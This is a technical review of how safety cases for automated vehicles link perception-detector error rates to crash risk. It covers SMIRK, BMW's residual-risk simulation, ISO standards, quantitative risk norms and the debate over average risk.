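*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, which the consultancy Adelard wrote for Britain's defence research laboratory, contains the two sample claims that led Salay and colleagues to develop ISCaP. The detector claim comes from a test in which YOLOv3, a camera-based detector, found 87 percent of traffic lights. The claim of at most 89 crashes per million miles comes instead from 110 disengagements, or takeovers by a human driver, in 1.4 million miles. That is 79 per million miles, so the figure of 89 apparently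 comes from counting every takeover as a crash and adding a margin for chance. A footnote gives the rate for conventional vehicles as about 2 crashes per million miles, so a vehicle could satisfy the claim and still crash about 45 times as often as a conventional one.

The template does include sample claims at levels between these two, such as that a tracker identifies 80 percent of pedestrians who are visible for at least a second, or that two cameras with 85 percent recall each both miss a vehicle 2 percent of the time. The second claim assumes the cameras fail independently. With the correlation of about 0.6 that Gottschalk and colleagues measured between neural networks, the figure would be 10 percent. No calculation links any of these claims to a crash rate. Adelard calls its examples "rather speculative" and uses them to show how poorly the usual test scores fit what a safety case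 needs.

Aurora, an automated-trucking company, has published a safety case framework that covers its whole development process. Salay and colleagues quote one of its most detailed claims, that the systems engineering process is "appropriate for safety critical design", and note that the framework makes no claims about components. An auditor could check the claim about the process, but it does not limit how often a truck may fail to detect a pedestrian.

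The most complete open example is SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs in a simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) published its software and full safety case. When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from collision, a camera-based detector checks whether it is a pedestrian. If it is, and a second network does not reject the image as unlike the training data, the car brakes at full force. The test conditions are easy, with clear daylight, a rural road, a top speed of 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian.

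| Requirement for the detector | Where the threshold came from | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| 93% accuracy within 80 m | An example in AMLAS, a guide to safety cases for machine learning | 95.9% |
| At most 7% of pedestrians missed within 50 m | An earlier study | 0.31% |
| At most 0.1 false alarms per 100 images within 80 m | The same earlier study | 0.42, or 0.012 with the second network |
| No pedestrian missed in more than one of five successive frames, in 99% of sequences | A paper on detecting pedestrians at crossings | 99.76% |

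The distance of 80 metres has a physical basis, because a car at 70 km/h travels 78 metres in four seconds, but the 93 percent has none. Borg and colleagues say they validated it in a feasibility analysis and in system tests. But the detector in the published results found 99.8 percent of pedestrians within 80 metres. (The 95.9 percent in the table is lower because its denominator also includes about 4,100 images that contain no pedestrian.) Tests of that detector cannot show that one with 93 percent accuracy would be safe.

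The link to collisions consists of 25 simulated pedestrian scenarios and 25 slightly altered copies. In each one, the car would hit the pedestrian unless SMIRK brakes. The testers record whether SMIRK brakes and the speed of any impact. Even if it brakes in all 50, the zero-failure rule supports only the claim that its failure rate is below about 6 percent. The researchers also chose the scenarios to cover every pair of conditions, such as a child and a fast car, rather than sampling driving at random. None of the detector requirements refers to crashes per hour or per kilometre.

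The safety case also does not use evidence of persistent misses in the results. If the detector's misses within 80 metres were independent, it would miss a pedestrian more than once in about 1 of 34,000 five-frame sequences. The observed rate was 1 in 420, about 80 times as high. Of the detector's 191 misses at any distance, 173 were within 50 metres, where the car has the least time to recover.

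### What standards and regulators ask for

| Standard | What it asks for | How it connects vehicle risk to the detector |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | An integrity level based on exposure, controllability and severity | It does not, because it covers only malfunctions |
| ISO 21448 | An acceptance criterion, which may be qualitative | It suggests a breakdown for higher automation levels but gives little method |
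| ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in vehicles | Evidence that a learned component meets its targets | It assumes that the manufacturer has already derived the targets |
| ISO/TS 5083, on automated driving | Quantitative acceptance criteria, as a suggestion | It offers only high-level guidance |
| UL 4600 | False negative and false positive rates for perception | It leaves the reasoning to the manufacturer |

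Much of this comparison comes from *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), by engineers from BMW, the safety consultancy exida and two other institutions. They point out that ISO/PAS 8800 refers back to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for the detector's targets, although neither standard explains how to derive them. A manufacturer could therefore follow all three documents and still have no justified error rate for its detector.

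ISO 26262 does set numerical limits for hardware. At its highest integrity level, random hardware faults may violate a safety requirement at most once in 100 million hours. Engineers can check this by taking the failure rates of standard components from databases and combining them in fault trees. A new detector has no such failure data, and how often it fails depends on the scene.

Regulators have mostly judged vehicles by criteria other than an overall crash rate. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, survey the rules as they stood in January 2024. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as passing prescribed equipment tests, and no authority approves a vehicle before sale. The regulator can later order a recall if a particular feature poses an unreasonable risk. In Europe, independent testers check a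 vehicle before an authority approves it, and UN Regulation 157 extended this approach to automated lane keeping in motorway traffic jams. Britain generally requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable. Koopman and Widen conclude that under both the American and the British approach, the question in practice is whether the manufacturer should have reduced a specific risk further. Neither approach depends on an overall crash rate or on the part of it that comes from perception.

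There is some official demand for a top-level risk number. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) says that road authorities want an assessment framework that is fair and easy to explain, and it proposes residual risk, added up over all driving scenarios, as an important measure.

### BMW's simulation of residual risk

Werling and colleagues describe the framework behind the development and approval of BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. It is the most direct evidence that a manufacturer can use a quantitative argument for a real product. The calculation has five steps:

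1. Engineers set an injury rate for the whole system that is below the human rate. In the worked example, human drivers cause one severe or fatal injury in 6.7 million hours.
2. They list hazardous scenarios and give each one a share of that rate.
3. They design redundant sensing. Camera, lidar and radar each judge whether to brake, and the car brakes if two of the three agree.
4. They measure how each sensor's detection distance varies with conditions such as speed, and build these relationships into a statistical model.
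5. They draw many random cases from the model, calculate the impact speed in each one and convert it into a probability of injury.

In the main example, the car ahead steers around a vehicle that has stopped partly in the lane. The automated car meets this situation once every 50 hours. To keep deaths in this scenario below one per billion hours, it can fail to avoid the stopped vehicle at most once in 2 million encounters. Observing 2 million encounters on the road would take 100 million hours of driving.

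The engineers instead simulate 100,000 cases. Because the model includes detection distances, a late detection can still reduce the impact speed, whereas a pass-or-fail test would count it as a complete miss. In the simulation, 56 of every million encounters cause a severe or fatal injury, or about one every 890,000 hours. That is more than seven times the human rate for all scenarios together, so the design fails. The simulation shows that high speed is mainly responsible, because all three sensors detect the obstacle later and the car needs longer to stop. The engineers therefore cap how much faster the car may drive than traffic in the next lane, at a value that brings the risk within budget.

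This treats dependence better than multiplying three average miss rates does, because the model includes a cause that delays all three sensors at once. It also allows for correlations that the measured conditions do not explain. But engineers can only estimate correlations that appear in their data. In a simpler example, three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians. Werling and colleagues assume independence and estimate that two sensors will miss the same pedestrian in about 11 of a million encounters. But if two sensors never detect some rare kind of pedestrian, a sample of 1,000 could easily include none of that kind.

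The margin of error on the simulated risk is about ±19 percent, but it covers only the randomness of the simulation. A million simulated cases would reduce it to 6 percent, even with no new information about the sensors or the road.

Werling and colleagues also acknowledge that no known method can guarantee a complete list of hazards, and that conditions may change after release, perhaps because of the automated cars themselves. They exclude software faults from the calculation because engineers have no accepted way to measure software reliability, and they rely on the development process to keep such faults rare. BMW therefore monitors its fleet and can switch the system off on particular stretches of road.

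Even small known risks can add up to the whole budget. For example, a tree falling between the car and the vehicle ahead would cause a severe injury about once in 1.7 billion hours. The engineers accept this risk without a countermeasure because it takes only 0.4 percent of the budget. But 250 risks of that size would use all of it, and a heavy-tailed system could have thousands of them.

The published figures do not show how safe the BMW system is, because Werling and colleagues chose them to explain the method and warn that this sacrifices some realism. They report that the fleet performs within expected norms, but give no mileage or incident counts. The system's narrow task also makes the analysis easier than it would be for a city robotaxi, which meets many more kinds of scenario, at higher speeds and with pedestrians nearby.

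### Which explanations fit the evidence

Top-level risk numbers are weakly supported mainly because nobody has measured one or two of the inputs well. Two models by overlapping groups of researchers differ by a factor of 10,000 on how often a missed hazard leads to a crash. In the stopped-car example, the permitted miss rate falls from 4.5 percent to 1 in 40 million if engineers stop assuming independence. Another common explanation, that a long calculation multiplies its uncertainties, matters less. If each of four inputs could be wrong by a factor of two, the result could be wrong by a factor of 16, and a manufacturer could allow for that by aiming for a crash rate 16 times lower.

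Safety cases also fail to carry confidence through from the tests to the top-level claim. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* calls combining doubts numerically "very much a research topic". According to the paper, assessors will in many cases discuss each doubt until it no longer seems significant, then call the remaining confidence "adequate". That may be sensible for a qualitative claim, but it gives no probability that a stated crash rate is right. Adding up the error probabilities of the separate tests solves this for sampling error, but doubts about the assumptions are harder to quantify.

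Frequent retraining makes results outdated. The same template calls for regression tests after a detector changes, and suggests releasing the new version to part of the fleet first. Several versions may then be on the road at once, each with its own short record. Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren (2025), in *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems*, still call frequent releases a safety imperative, because an update can also remove a danger. Retraining is a good explanation for weak fleet evidence about the current software, but a less convincing one for weak evidence from detector tests, because developers can rerun those tests on stored recordings within days.

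Secrecy makes all of this hard to judge from outside. Gyllenhammar and colleagues find the published safety cases of Waymo and Aurora too vague to apply directly, and both companies may have detailed calculations that they do not publish. Koopman and Widen complain that even the crash reports American companies must file can omit the location as a trade secret. But secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, because studies that used public data and published every step, including ISCaP, also ended up with weak bounds or untested assumptions.

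The lack of a legal requirement probably matters more. A convincing estimate of how often missed detections cause crashes would take years of measurements with a particular vehicle, and no rule that Koopman and Widen describe would reward that work. A requirement would not itself produce the missing data, but it would give companies a reason to collect them and regulators a reason to ask for them.

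Until recently, manufacturers also had little need for a top-level risk number. In a car with driver assistance, the driver can correct most errors, so a higher failure rate is tolerable. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system that is allowed to fail once every 1,000 hours, provided a simple limiter prevents violent steering. By the zero-failure rule, 3,000 hours of driving without a failure can demonstrate that rate. Betschinske and colleagues describe such road testing as the traditional way to validate systems that a driver still supervises. When the driver may look away, the tolerable rate is thousands of times lower, and road testing becomes impractical as a way to demonstrate it.

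Companies have instead relied on good development practice before release and on fleet results afterwards. Good practice makes certain mistakes less likely, but nobody can convert that reduction into crashes per hour. Fleet results come too late to justify driving the first million kilometres.

The evidence suggests that top-level risk numbers stayed weakly supported mainly because measurements are missing, and the lack of any requirement helps explain why they are still missing. BMW's approval suggests that a manufacturer can support these numbers much better when the system's task is narrow and its engineers plan the calculation from the start.

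### The case for a quantitative risk norm

Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, want to start from numerical limits on harm instead of the usual list of every hazard in every driving situation. An automated vehicle could meet a practically endless number of situations, and its own decisions affect how often it meets them. For instance, a car that slows down near parked vehicles needs to brake hard for a child less often.

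Their norm sets a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, such as minor injuries, severe injuries and deaths. Engineers then sort all possible incidents into types and give each type a maximum frequency. For every consequence class, the contributions must stay within the limit:

Σ (frequency of incident type × share of those incidents with this consequence) < acceptable frequency

Suppose the norm allows one severe injury in 10 million hours. The figures below are invented.

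| Incident type | Maximum frequency | Share causing a severe injury | Severe injuries per 100 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist at over 10 km/h | Once in 4 million hours | 20% | 5 |
| Hitting another vehicle at over 30 km/h | Once in 1 million hours | 3% | 3 |
| All other incidents | – | – | 2 |
| Total | | | 10 |

The last type makes the list complete by definition, so a hazard that nobody foresaw still counts against a limit. This is an advantage over adding up known hazards, but it does not make the limit easier to verify. To show by driving alone that all other incidents cause at most two severe injuries in 100 million hours, testers would need 150 million hours without such an injury. Warg and colleagues accept that engineers still have to analyse scenarios and failures when they design the vehicle. They also leave the limits open because they consider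 acceptable risk partly a political question.

Gyllenhammar and colleagues, at the software company Zenseact and the Swedish university KTH, propose that the vehicle use the norm while driving. It would estimate the probability of each type of accident from the current traffic, the state of its sensors and statistics about rare events, such as animals running into the road. It would choose a speed and distance that keep the expected harm within the norm. If fog shortened the camera's range, for example, the vehicle would slow down.

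The proposal depends on the perception system estimating its own uncertainty correctly. If the detector misses a pedestrian and reports a clear road with high confidence, the vehicle will not slow down for them. Gyllenhammar and colleagues list statistically reliable perception and most of the other lowest-level claims in their argument as open research problems. They also concede that some safety concerns cannot be quantified and that the norm must be accompanied by qualitative requirements.

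### The objection to average risk

Koopman, the safety engineer who popularized the heavy-tail argument, and Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, do not think a low average risk is enough. In one of their hypothetical cases, automated vehicles halve the number of road deaths, but everyone they kill is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another, they cut pedestrian deaths by 90 percent but cause all the remaining ones by rolling through stop signs. Few people would call either outcome acceptable, even though both involve fewer deaths than average human driving.

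Part of the objection is about fairness. An average can improve while a vulnerable group faces more danger, and the same can happen with a detector's score. If 1 pedestrian in 500 uses a wheelchair and a detector misses wheelchair users ten times as often as other people, its overall miss rate rises by less than 2 percent, a difference most tests would not detect.

Koopman and Widen want computer drivers held to the same legal standard as human drivers. A person who runs a red light and kills someone cannot avoid liability by pointing to decades of safe driving. On this view, a manufacturer should be liable for a negligent act even if its fleet saves lives overall.

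They also warn that an average can hide which of a car's systems makes it safer. Suppose automatic emergency braking prevents 20 percent of crashes, and an automated driver in the same car raises the remaining number by 10 percent. The car still crashes 12 percent less often than an older car with neither system, but it would be safer with the automated driver switched off.

Koopman and Widen call a crash rate below that of comparable human drivers "necessary but insufficient", and add requirements on negligence, the transfer of risk, ethics, regulation and conformity with industry standards. But the standards they recommend contain no method for predicting a detector's effect on crashes. Conformity can give an assessor more reason to trust a manufacturer's engineering, though it cannot replace an estimate of that effect.

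The two sides are closer than the dispute suggests. Gyllenhammar and colleagues say that a norm can also limit the risk in particular situations, and engineers could add separate limits for pedestrians, road workers or children near school buses. Such limits would answer much of the fairness objection but require more evidence. If a group accounts for a tenth of road deaths, showing that its death rate is no higher than with human drivers takes ten times as much failure-free driving. At Germany's average death rate, the required distance would rise from 750 million to 7.5 billion kilometres. For very small groups, direct tests of whether the detector finds them will be more informative than any crash statistic. A ban on specific negligent acts, such as passing a stopped school bus, needs no crash statistics, because a single recorded violation shows that the vehicle broke it.
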